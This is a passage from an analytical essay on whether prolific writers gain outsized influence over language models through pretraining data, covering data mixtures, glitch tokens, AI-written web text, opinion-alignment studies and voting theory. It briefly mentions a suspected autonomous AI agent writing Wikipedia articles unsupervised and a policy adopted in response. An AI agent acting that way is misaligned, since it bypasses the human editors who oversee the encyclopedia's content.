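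Mixing can also reduce the weight of prolific writers. Freeburg reports that books made up about 15% of the Pile in 2020, 4.5% of the mixture for Meta's first Llama model in 2023, and 0.2% of Dolma, an open corpus, in 2024. Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, has no books source. A novelist who writes far more than almost anyone on social media may have little or no weight in a model trained on Dolma 3. Commercial developers rarely publish their mixtures, so their models may weight books differently.

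*Olmo 3* documents a current recipe in unusual detail. Its developers selected six trillion training tokens from a pool of nine trillion. One of their methods sets the mix of sources, given how many tokens each can supply, and another samples higher-quality documents more often. They saved small but valuable sources for midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining. Someone whose writing appears only in such a source has no weight during pretraining but may have a large weight during midtraining, when the corpus is much smaller.

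Training for longer has little effect on these shares. The largest OLMo 2 model went through its corpus about one and a half times, which raised the repetition factor by roughly the same amount for every author.

### Why developers don't weight by author

Developers make these choices about pages and websites, rarely about people. Most corpora have no author field. A crawled page comes with an address and a date, but the author's name may be anywhere in the text or missing, one person may use several names, and one page may contain comments by fifty people. Gururangan and colleagues say the standard corpora are too large and include too little author information for researchers to measure who wrote them. They used school newspapers because they could look up each school's ZIP code. They also warn that tracking authors on a large scale would amount to invasive surveillance.

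Developers have little reason to weight authors equally, because they usually choose filters and data mixtures that raise a model's test scores, and those scores don't measure how equally authors are weighted. To limit how much one person contributes, developers would first need to know which texts that person wrote.

### The Reddit users who counted

Members of the Reddit forum r/counting count upward together, one number per comment. They had reached nearly five million after almost a decade, according to *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*. The most active member, davidjl123, posted 163,477 times, as Willison (2023) notes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. At four tokens a number, those posts contain about 650,000 tokens, as many as in five novels.

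Several members' usernames, or parts of them, are single tokens in the vocabulary OpenAI made for GPT-2. Such vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with very short pieces of text and repeatedly merges the neighboring pair that occurs most often in a sample. An unusual name gets its own token only if it is common in that sample. But developers often build the vocabulary separately from the model, and may use different text for each.

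The names seem to have been almost absent from the text used to train the model. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that the tokens for two of them, TheNitromeFan and SolidGoldMagikarp, never occur in OpenWebText. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for neglected tokens by examining the numbers that models store for each token, then tested the candidates with prompts that would make a model repeat an ordinary token. In the largest GPT-2 model, 67 candidates failed, meaning the model always gave them a probability below 1%. Several of these were parts of usernames.

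The SolidGoldMagikarp token wasn't among the failures in GPT-2, but it did fail in GPT-J and Phi-2, which other organizations trained on their own data with GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-J had 200 failures, while GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same corpus for the vocabulary and the model, had only 10. This supports the view that the problem comes from a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model.

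A model learns nothing about a token it never sees in training. When users asked GPT-4 to repeat " davidjl", it produced strings such as "jndl" and "JDL".

It is less certain how the names became common enough to get their own tokens. Matthew Watkins, who helped discover the odd tokens, found that six of them matched usernames in the top ten of the r/counting hall of fame, which makes a coincidence very unlikely. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* infers from neighboring entries in the vocabulary that OpenAI's sample included Reddit posts with the usernames attached. A commenter on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, the post that described the odd tokens, suggests instead that the names came from a file on GitHub.

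Another commenter there guesses that OpenAI later filtered out comments without real sentences. OpenAI may not have needed such a filter, because it built GPT-2's corpus from the pages that Reddit users linked to, not from their comments. If the Reddit explanation is right, these people posted enough while counting to get their names into the vocabulary, but the numbers they posted had almost no weight in the model.

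### Machine-written text

Programs can write far more than any person. Lsjbot, created by the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, used databases to generate millions of short articles, mostly about species and places, for the Swedish and Cebuano editions of Wikipedia. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is one of the largest by article count, with about six million articles, most of them written by Lsjbot. A corpus that took its Cebuano text mainly from Wikipedia could give one program most of the weight in that language, although length rules and fuzzy deduplication would probably remove many of Lsjbot's short, formulaic articles.

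Language models can write on any subject and vary their wording, so deduplication removes less of their text. Estimates of how much of the new web they write depend heavily on what counts as AI-written. In 2025 the marketing software company Ahrefs found some AI-generated text on about 74% of 900,000 new pages, but only about 2.5% of the pages were entirely AI-written. The marketing firm Graphite estimated the same year that about half of new English-language articles were mainly AI-written. Both relied on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes, and neither measured how many of the pages would pass a training corpus's filters.

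If a model wrote "bad" and "good" in exactly the proportions of its corpus, adding its text to the next corpus would leave those proportions unchanged. But most chatbots strongly favor their most likely answers. If a model trained on the pizza corpus added 100 posts at temperature 0, all of them would say "bad". The share of "good" would fall from 9% to 4.5%, and the prolific poster's opinion would gain weight even though the poster had written nothing new.

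On March 20, 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a policy against using language models to generate or rewrite articles (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The earlier rule had covered only new articles written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and most supported the change. Earlier that month, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the policy, said an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a human editor, even one using AI.

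Bots already made about 15% of contributions to Wikipedia, according to Reeves and colleagues. Wikipedia's new policy still lets editors use language models to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as the model adds no content of its own. It also allows AI translation, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The German edition had already adopted a broader ban, with support from almost two-thirds of voters.

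## How much of the weighting shows in what models say

Collection, filtering and mixing determine how many effective tokens each author has. The fourth premise, that prolific writers have outsized influence on what models say, also depends on how closely a model's output follows its corpus. Suppose 91% of the training text on some question takes one side. The model may take that side 91% of the time, as the linear pool predicts. It may instead do so less often, which would reduce the advantage of heavy writers, or nearly always, which would leave everyone else with almost no influence.

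### Names and spellings

The most direct test of whether output follows frequency uses OLMo 3, whose whole corpus is public. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched all 7.4 trillion tokens for the names of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products. Half were the most frequent of their type in a random sample, and half the least frequent. The researchers then asked two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to score the popularity of each one from 0 to 1,000 and then to compare them in pairs.

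The rank correlation between the corpus counts and the rankings from the comparisons was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger, where 1 would mean an identical order. Wikipedia page views, an outside measure of fame, correlated with the counts at 0.76. Among the rare names alone, page views barely correlated with the counts (0.10), while the models' rankings correlated with them weakly (0.28 and 0.31).

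Mozafari and colleagues conclude that models' popularity judgments come mainly from the training data. The overall figures make the relation look stronger than it is, because a sample that mixes very common and very rare names is easy to put in roughly the right order. Among the common names alone, the correlations fall to 0.45 and 0.51. Rank correlations also don't measure proportion. They would be the same whether a model treated a name with a thousand times more mentions as twice as popular or a million times as popular.

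*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the probabilities themselves. Across 22 models, the average log-probability of a name had a mean rank correlation of 0.70 with its Wikipedia page views, a proxy for corpus counts.

Many English words have one American and one British form, so the American share of pretraining text can be compared more closely with the American share of model output. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 such pairs, some of them different words for the same thing. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the occurrences in six pretraining corpora, and American vocabulary made up 61% to 75%. Nayeem and Rafiei then asked ten models for answers of about 50 words and classified each answer as American or British by its phrasing. Between 66% and 79% of the answers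 were American.

That looks close to proportional. A mixture of authors would also produce this result, since British writers use British forms throughout, so about a quarter of the answers should sound entirely British. But most of the corpora were not the ones used to train the models tested, and a share of words isn't directly comparable to a share of answers. Short answers with few regional clues may also be classified as British or American by chance, which would hide a stronger American preference.

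The same experiment shows how far a prompt can shift the weights. According to the formula for contextual weight, a request for British English should give British writers nearly all the weight. The table shows the percentage of answers to encyclopedic questions that were still in American English.

| Model | Asked for English | Asked for British English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% |
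| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 47% |
| Falcon3-7B | 74% | 66% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 74% | 70% |

The smallest models barely changed. They may not distinguish British from American writers well enough to follow one group, or they may be bad at following instructions. For users of such models, the overall share of American text matters more than the request.

### How the leading answer gains ground

One-word answers are much more lopsided than spellings. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one word in each of 96 categories, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees. On average, the most common answer in a category took 63% of all answers. If the models had drawn from the same set of answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text, the favorite would have taken 12%. The models' favorite was also the most frequent word in ordinary text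 in only 14 of the 96 categories. When asked to pick any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, although it ranked 113th among their 122 different answers by frequency in ordinary text.

This alone does not refute volume weighting, because the relevant count is how often "oak" follows a request to name a tree, not how often it occurs anywhere. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but people asked for a vegetable may still think of carrots first. Parikh therefore also compared the models with people who had listed members of the same categories. The models' answers were more concentrated than the people's in 18 of the 20 categories both had answered.

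Pretrained models may err in the opposite direction. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares Pythia's predictions with cloze tests, in which people fill in the next word of a sentence. Pythia tended to give higher probabilities to words that more people chose, but it gave people's answers too little probability in total.

On opinion questions, finished models often drop minority answers. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) calls this "majority-default collapse". In 57% of the question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions put to people in many countries, no answer had more than 60% support. On these divided questions, a model prompted in the ordinary way still put too much probability on one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a test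 in which a model answered 50 times for each of 100 combinations of a survey question and an imagined respondent. For 57 of the combinations, it gave the same answer every time.

Models also represent minority opinions less well when they summarize what many people think. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two policy questions. Every model's summaries represented participants less well if they had said that most Americans would disagree with them.

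Some of this narrowing comes from the task, because anyone guessing a stranger's answer from a few facts does best by staying near the average. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) also tested a random forest, a standard statistical method that involves no language model. The random forest's predictions of individual survey answers varied 72% as much as people's real answers, compared with 67% to 85% for language models.

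Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, avoided that problem by setting the shares themselves. They chose survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They reworded some of the questions in 25 ways each and built eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Then they trained three pretrained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on these sets, using five sequences of post-training methods.

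In all five sequences, when one group supplied more than half of the examples, the model's answers agreed with that group at a rate higher than its share of the examples. The result held when Liu and colleagues measured the models' full probabilities instead of their top answers, and when they tested the models on the training examples. On questions that the training sets did not cover, the models shifted in the same direction but by less, and the effect leveled off once a group had less than 30% or more than 70% of the examples.

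One of the five sequences was supervised fine-tuning alone, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. It uses the same loss as pretraining, so an ideal model would have reproduced each group's share of the examples exactly. Real models exaggerated these shares, but the effect mostly disappeared when they reasoned before answering. Agreement with a group then rose almost linearly with its share.

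### What temperature can repair

Sampling at a low temperature strengthens the leading answer, so a higher temperature might bring back the others. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that lowering the temperature increased the error against real surveys with every prompting method it tried. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also found a closer match at higher temperatures and chose 0.9, partly to limit invalid answers.

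High temperatures help less reliably. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) asked GPT-3.5 whether texts were offensive or abusive, using 101 texts from each of three datasets, and compared its answers with those of human annotators. When they raised the temperature from about 0 to 2, the average gap between the model and the annotators, on a scale from 0 to 2, shrank from 0.51 to 0.44 in one dataset and grew from 0.15 to 0.20 in another. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) tried five temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and found almost no practical difference. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), raising the temperature above the default made three models worse at reproducing the correlations between people's scores on different questionnaires.

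A single temperature can't restore the corpus odds when later training has exaggerated them more on some questions than on others. Suppose the odds of "bad" in the corpus are 10 to 1 on two questions, and later training raises them to 1,000 to 1 on the first and leaves the second alone. A temperature of 3 brings the first back to 10 to 1 but lowers the second to about 2 to 1.

### Whose opinions

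Surveys give every respondent about the same weight, whether or not they write online. If volume weighting carries through to a model's opinions, those opinions should be closer to the ones in its corpus than to the public's.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) took questions that Pew had asked Americans and compared the probability a model gave to each answer option with the answers of different demographic groups. Pretrained models came closer to the public as a whole than models further trained on human feedback did. The pretrained models most resembled people with lower incomes and moderate views, while the feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One of OpenAI's feedback-trained models typically put nearly all of its probability on a single answer.

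More recent work supports the contrast between pretrained and finished models but shows that neither matches the public well. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a population's opinions out of a model, using 59 Pew questions on economics and three pretrained models, each paired with its finished version. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual respondent, and the researchers add up the answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of people would choose each option.

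The table gives the average error, measured as the fraction of answers that would have to change to match the survey. Guessing an equal split among the options gives an error of 0.27.

| Model | Emulation, pretrained | Emulation, finished | Estimation, pretrained | Estimation, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

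Training after pretraining made the models mostly better at estimation, which involves describing disagreement among people, but worse at expressing that disagreement by emulating people. The finished models' answers were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the pretrained models' answers, even at a temperature of 1.5.

By this measure, though, the pretrained models did hardly better than the equal split. They clearly beat it on a second measure, which penalizes an answer less if it is close to the right one on the scale. An error of about a quarter could come from a corpus that differs from the public, but a noisy model would also produce one. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research that found surveys unusable for pretrained models because the answers changed too much with the wording. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that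 the survey dates from 2019, while the models' training text runs into 2024 or later.

Two studies compare models with their corpora as well as with people. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases from a survey that had asked at least 1,500 people about each case. The study searched five corpora by keyword for each case and had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. The answers of two OLMo models had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with the documents in Dolma, their pretraining corpus, and no significant correlation with the survey respondents' answers.

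In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the stances of three model families with those in their training data on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They classified samples of documents from the training corpora and asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements, each 2,160 times. Across the issues, the stances of the models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 before post-training. For Pythia, it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

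Both results are consistent with models reflecting their corpora more than the public, but neither isolates the effect of any one corpus. The four pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would match a corpus it had never seen about as well as its own. Xu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, matched Dolma better than it matched people. Correlation also can't detect exaggeration, because a model that doubled the strength of every stance would match just as well. Both studies count each document once, regardless of length, so neither weights documents by their number of tokens.

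### What survives later training

Much of the pretraining pattern survives, but later training changes its strength and adds new habits. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B 4,442 questions that called for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly, and then set each question in 30 everyday situations. The pretrained model had a fixed answer that survived the change of setting on 9.8% of the questions, and the finished model on 12.6%. Fixed answers that depended on the wording rose much more, from 8.0% to 38.9%. After supervised fine-tuning, 62% of the most stable answers matched the pretrained model's favorite, against 21% of the least stable ones. Changes to pretraining text can also outlast post-training. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers varied how the pretraining text portrayed AI and then gave all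 the models identical post-training. The models that had seen more positive portrayals remained better behaved. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that gaps between models with different pretraining narrowed during later training but did not close. However, *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's stances on contested topics very early and that later preference training changes them little, so the choice of fine-tuning examples can outweigh what the model learned from the corpus. Some habits have little to do with the corpus. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that "testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in model-written English and 7 times in comparable human text, and that the phrase is rare or absent in the output of pretrained models. None of these studies gives a single percentage for how much of the pretraining pattern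 survives, but which way a model leans on an issue seems more durable than the proportions in which it gives different answers.

### The experiment that is missing

Almost all of these studies measure how often something occurs in a corpus, without recording who wrote it. A hundred mentions by one person count the same as one mention each by a hundred people, both in the counts for OLMo and in the training loss. The counts therefore test part of the theory, but they can't show whether prolific people shift a model away from what the rest of the community would have said.

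The main exception is the research by Waight and colleagues on Chinese state media, which identifies an author and traces its text into models. Given the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, commercial models completed 3% to 10% of them, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later found substantially higher rates in newer models. The team also found that, across 37 countries where one language dominates, models asked in the national language gave answers more favorable to the government where the press was less free. But their training experiment added state media text to a model that had already finished pretraining, so it didn't test the effect of changing how much each author counts in a fixed corpus.

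Liu and colleagues come closer to controlling the shares, but members of their groups can't gain influence by writing more, because each group's opinion is its majority answer in a survey. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains models on the same corpus with different weights for its authors and then compares the models' opinions or values.

Such an experiment would need text with reliable author labels, for example the complete archive of a forum. The researchers would multiply each author's part of the loss by a factor v_a:

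> loss = − Σ_a v_a · Σ log p(token | tokens before it), with the inner sum over the tokens that a wrote
>
> v_a = N_a^(−γ)

N_a is again the number of tokens author a wrote. At γ = 0, every token counts equally, as in ordinary training. At γ = 1, every author has the same total weight, and values in between give weightings between these two. Every model would have the same size and starting parameters and would train on the same text in the same order, so that only γ differed.

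Reweighting that puts most of the weight on a small part of the text effectively leaves the model less data to learn from, and the model may change for that reason alone. To control for this, the researchers could train another model with the same multipliers shuffled among the documents, so that the weights are equally uneven but no longer depend on who wrote what. Repeating each run from different starting parameters would show how much the results vary by chance.

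The questions would have to be ones on which heavy and light writers disagree, because otherwise every value of γ predicts the same answers. Korean news comments would be a natural choice, since the most active commenters are much more hostile than the rest. For each question, the researchers would classify the position each author took and calculate the share p of the weighted text on one side. Then they would sample many continuations from the pretrained model at temperature 1, find the share q on the same side, and fit

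> log( q / (1 − q) ) = α + β · log( p / (1 − p) )

A model that followed its weighted corpus exactly would have α = 0 and β = 1. A β above 1 would mean the model exaggerated majorities, and a β below 1 would mean it flattened them. Surveys are unreliable for pretrained models, so the prompts should be the openings of ordinary posts, in several wordings, rather than questionnaires.

Finally, every model would get the same post-training and repeat the tests, along with survey questions, which finished models answer more consistently. A survey of the forum's members, including those who never post, would provide a human comparison. For the pizza community, an ordinarily trained model should output "bad" 91% of the time, one that weights everyone who posted equally should output it 10% of the time, and 55% of the surveyed members would say it. If the models differed before post-training but not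 after it, the fourth premise would hold for pretrained models and fail for chatbots. If they still differed after it, the size of the difference would show how much extra weight prolific writers have in the finished chatbot.

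## Whether prolific writers should count for more

Even if that experiment showed that prolific writers pull a finished chatbot towards their opinions, this would be a fault only if they didn't deserve the extra weight. The case for weighting by volume has three premises: people who write more know more, they have more at stake, and a model needs all the text it can get. Each is partly true, but only the last supports counting tokens, and only for part of what a model learns.

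### Competence

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for unequal votes in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted nearly every adult to have a vote, but he worried that manual laborers would then form the great majority and the standard of political intelligence would be too low, so he proposed extra votes for the educated. He saw a wide gap between denying most people the vote and giving each of them as much weight as the best-educated person in the community. Many commentators treat this plural voting as a temporary step towards universal suffrage, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that Mill meant it to last.

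Mill wanted to give extra votes to educated people, whereas the pretraining loss gives more weight to people who write more. He also held that the educated must never have enough extra votes to outvote everyone else. Volume weighting has no such limit, and the prolific poster in the pizza community has 91 of the 100 votes.

Some philosophers still defend giving more power to the knowledgeable, a position now known as epistocracy. Mathematics supports unequal weights in one special case. Suppose all voters want the same thing, the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and make their mistakes independently. If p is a voter's probability of being right, the weights that give the group its best chance are

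> w = log( p / (1 − p) )

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey reject Mill's scheme, but in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) they allow that extra power for the better informed may be acceptable in a case like this. The formula justifies only modest differences, however. Someone who is right 90% of the time deserves about five times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. To deserve 91 times the weight, they would have to be wrong only about once in ten quadrillion questions. That ratio is reasonable only if the others are hardly better than a coin toss. If the others are right 51% of the time, an accuracy of 97% is enough.

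It is also unclear whether heavy writers are more competent. The best evidence that they are comes from *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made* (Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen, 2009), which found that edits by Wikipedia's most active contributors last longer. Those edits may be more accurate, but the contributors may also be more skilled with the site's rules, since they cited community norms more often to justify their changes. They did significantly more work than other editors from their first day, before they had any experience of the site.

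Film reviews on Amazon allow a more direct comparison of quality and quantity, because readers can mark a review as helpful. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015), in *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, analyzed almost 8 million reviews by 889,176 people and counted a review as good if at least one reader had found it helpful. By that test, 64% of the reviews were good, and 66% of the reviewers had written at least one good review. The researchers concluded that quality is not strongly correlated with activity. They measured only volume on Facebook and Twitter, because a good tweet is hard to define.

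Their figures do suggest that the heaviest reviewers were helpful somewhat more often. The most active 4% of reviewers wrote half of all the reviews, while 2.5% wrote half of the helpful ones. But a review needed only one reader's approval to count as helpful, and a review that more people see is more likely to get it.

If quality hardly varies with activity, most good text comes from prolific people because most text does. That is a reason to keep their text in a corpus, but it doesn't show that their opinions are better informed than anyone else's. In the Korean news comments, the heaviest commenters were the most hostile.

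Even expertise may not justify extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that technical knowledge gives nobody the right to represent other people's interests. Experts may legitimately have more influence, but they should get it by persuading voters, who then cast their own ballots. A prolific poster can influence human readers in the same way, by convincing ten neighbors who may then post against pineapple themselves. But volume weighting gives the poster 91 ballots even if the posts convince nobody.

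### Stakes and effort

A person who writes constantly about a subject may do so because it matters more to them than to others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power in any decision should be proportional to individual stakes, a principle that seems to favor such people. They define stakes as how much the choice between the options affects a person's interests, broadly understood as human flourishing. They argue that the principle explains why towns decide local matters, why individuals decide where they live, and why a mildly interested majority should not be able to impose a heavy loss on a minority.

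They back the principle with a theorem about voting. Let I_i(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. In a vote between x and y, each person gets the weight

> w_i = | f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y)) |

If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, x wins exactly when the sum of f(I_i(x)) over all people is larger than the sum of f(I_i(y)), because the votes for x add up to the total gain from choosing it and the votes for y add up to the total loss. Since this ranks options by a single number, majorities can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

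Suppose the pizza community must decide whether its canteen should keep pineapple pizza on the menu. With one vote each, the 55 members who think it bad outvote the 45 who think it good. If keeping it would lower the well-being of each of the 55 by one unit and raise that of each of the 45 by two, a vote weighted by these effects would be 90 to 55 for keeping it.

The prolific poster would deserve 91 times an occasional poster's weight only if the decision affected the prolific poster 91 times as much. Posting often is weak evidence of that. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough for extra power. They also require weights to be set separately for each pair of options. Contextual weight partly meets this requirement because it varies by subject, but it still depends on how much a person wrote rather than on what they stand to gain or lose.

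How to weight votes by stakes is disputed. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections, and they defend a rival, the Independent Proportionality Criterion, which they ground in personal autonomy.

The best stakes-based argument for weighting by volume concerns the silent members. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that abstention can make an equal vote behave like a weighted one. If 40% of people have high stakes and 60% have low stakes, the minority wins once more than a third of the majority abstains. By the same reasoning, the 90 members who never posted about pizza may not care about it, and a rule that ignores them may do little harm. But abstaining can only reduce a person's weight from one to zero, so it can't give anyone a weight of 91.

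People also stay silent for reasons other than indifference. Writing takes time, and the United Nations estimates that about a quarter of the world's people were offline in 2025 and that more than 700 million adults lack basic literacy. Linguists have long known that most people seldom write at length even where literacy is common. Young children and future generations have a large stake in many decisions but write nothing. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the voting power of people who cannot represent themselves to trustees, chosen because they are likely to judge those people's interests correctly. The group that edited Wikipedia pages about animal welfare acted as a kind of trustee for animals, but under volume weighting anyone can take on that role by writing enough.

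Token counts measure effort poorly, which weakens the alternative argument that writers earn their influence through effort, whatever their stakes. Pasting the same complaint 91 times takes a few minutes, while writing a careful paragraph may take a morning. With a chatbot, a person can now produce a book-length text in less time than it takes to read it.

### Usefulness, and questions of fact

Developers use as much good text as they can because a model learns grammar, idiom and general knowledge from examples. A novelist's hundredth chapter still adds to what the model can learn about English sentences, and it matters little for this purpose that one person wrote all hundred. But the same loss also teaches the model which opinions usually follow a given prompt. Needing the novelist's text to teach language doesn't justify giving the novelist's opinions a hundredfold weight.

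On questions of fact, a high count might still be informative. If many people report that a bridge is closed, it probably is. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, formalizes this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a majority vote between two options and assumes that the voters are independent and that each is competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong.

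If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine independent voters is right about 73% of the time, and a majority of 91 about 97% of the time. But 91 posts by one person are still a single witness, and remain 60% reliable. A standard formula from statistics covers the cases in between. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average judgment is about as precise as that of

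> n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

independent voters. Ninety-one people with a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they read the same newspaper, count as about nine.

In practice, prolific writers seem far from independent of one another. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper compared the small group of Twitter users who wrote half of all tweets with the rest. Links within the small group were about 30 times as dense as links among the rest. The researchers conclude that such concentration undermines the independence that the wisdom of crowds requires.

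The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann doubt that any real electorate satisfies Condorcet's assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a weaker theorem, in which large crowds make mistakes but still do better than small groups. In a later handbook chapter, also called *Jury Theorems*, they argue that independence and competence are hard to satisfy together. Making votes independent requires holding fixed whatever influences all the voters at once, such as a misleading news report. Given such a report, however, most voters may be more likely to be wrong than right. Larger groups are still more reliable under the weaker theorem, but a prolific author adds posts without making the group larger.

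How often a claim appears in text can mislead about the facts even when each mention comes from a different person, because people write about what seems worth mentioning. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026), in *Majoritarian Signals*, cite a program that extracted facts from text and found the statement that a person may have eyes about 625 times as often as the one that a person may have a spleen. They add that modern language models can sometimes correct for this from context.

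### Questions of value

Jury theorems apply only where one of the options is correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. It holds when the question is whether a bridge is closed, but probably not when the question is whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Where there is no right answer, testimony can't add up to evidence for one, and we learn no more about the poster's taste from the 91st post than from the first.

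The usual alternative is to give each person the same weight. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* reports that political theorists widely regard equal weight for each individual's opinion as the defining feature of democracy. It quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who bases this principle on the equal intrinsic worth of all human beings. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also arrive at equal weights for general elections, but their reason is that all citizens have roughly comparable stakes in them.

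A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are simply true, could object that jury theorems apply to values too, but the theorems would still support counting separate people. The realist could give extra weight to people with moral insight, but would need a way to recognize it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that there is a publicly acceptable way to measure it above a basic threshold, and text volume is an especially poor candidate.

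Many sentences contain both facts and values. "The council wasted £2 million on the bridge" states how much was spent and condemns the spending. A rule that weighted testimony and opinion differently would have to separate the two within a single post, which next-token prediction cannot do.

### Can a model show what the majority thinks?

Some lawyers hope to use language models as evidence of what most people think or mean. Many legal standards depend on shared understandings, such as the ordinary meaning of a contract term, the care a reasonable person would take, or whether a brand name has become a generic word. In a 2024 US insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and described their answers in a concurring opinion.

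Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, propose a general framework for this practice. They start from the premise that generative models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training data. In an earlier experiment, they and their colleagues trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures of either two or ten circles. When asked for 1,000 new pictures, it produced some with other numbers of circles but strongly favored two and ten. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren call such patterns "majoritarian signals" and recommend that courts treat them as evidence that the other side can challenge, much like surveys and dictionaries.

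They acknowledge that corpora contain mostly English text and may be out of date, that coordinated propaganda can distort what looks like the majority view, and that training after pretraining can change it again. In 2022, only 3% of an image generator's pictures of judges showed women, although more than a third of US judges were women. They suggest combining several models and having the parties disclose their prompts, so that opponents can look for cherry-picked answers.

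Unequal volume is a further difficulty, and neither remedy addresses it. Combining models doesn't help if the same people wrote most of the text behind all of them. Suppose each person a either holds a view (x_a = 1) or does not (x_a = 0), writes N_a posts, and always posts in line with their view. Then

> share of the text = share of the people + Cov(N, x) / (average number of posts)

The covariance, Cov(N, x), is positive if people who hold the view write more than average. In the pizza community, 55% of people think pineapple on pizza is bad. The average is one post per person and the covariance is 0.36, so the text share is 91%, which is the correct figure for the share of posts that express this view.

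At least the same side is ahead in the text and among the people, but this is luck. If the prolific poster changed sides, 54% of the people would still think it bad, but none of the text would express that view.

The same gap can be written in terms of the effective number of authors, n_eff:

> gap = r · √( n / n_eff − 1 ) · √( s(1 − s) )

Here n is the number of people, s is the share of them who hold the view, and r is the correlation between holding it and writing a lot. In the pizza community r is only about 0.08, which would look negligible in most surveys, but the text is so concentrated that this correlation moves the result by 36 points. On a site with a million authors where the top 1% wrote 80% of the text, a correlation of 0.05 would make an evenly split community look split at least 70 to 30.

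The last factor in the formula is largest when people are evenly divided and shrinks as they approach agreement. On the same site, with the same correlation, a view that 99% of people share would move by only about four points. A corpus can therefore be good evidence that "dog" doesn't mean "cat", or that a brand name has become an ordinary word, but if people disagree about how much care a reasonable person takes, it is much weaker evidence of that standard. Courts mostly need help with disputed cases such as the trampoline, on which few people have written anything.

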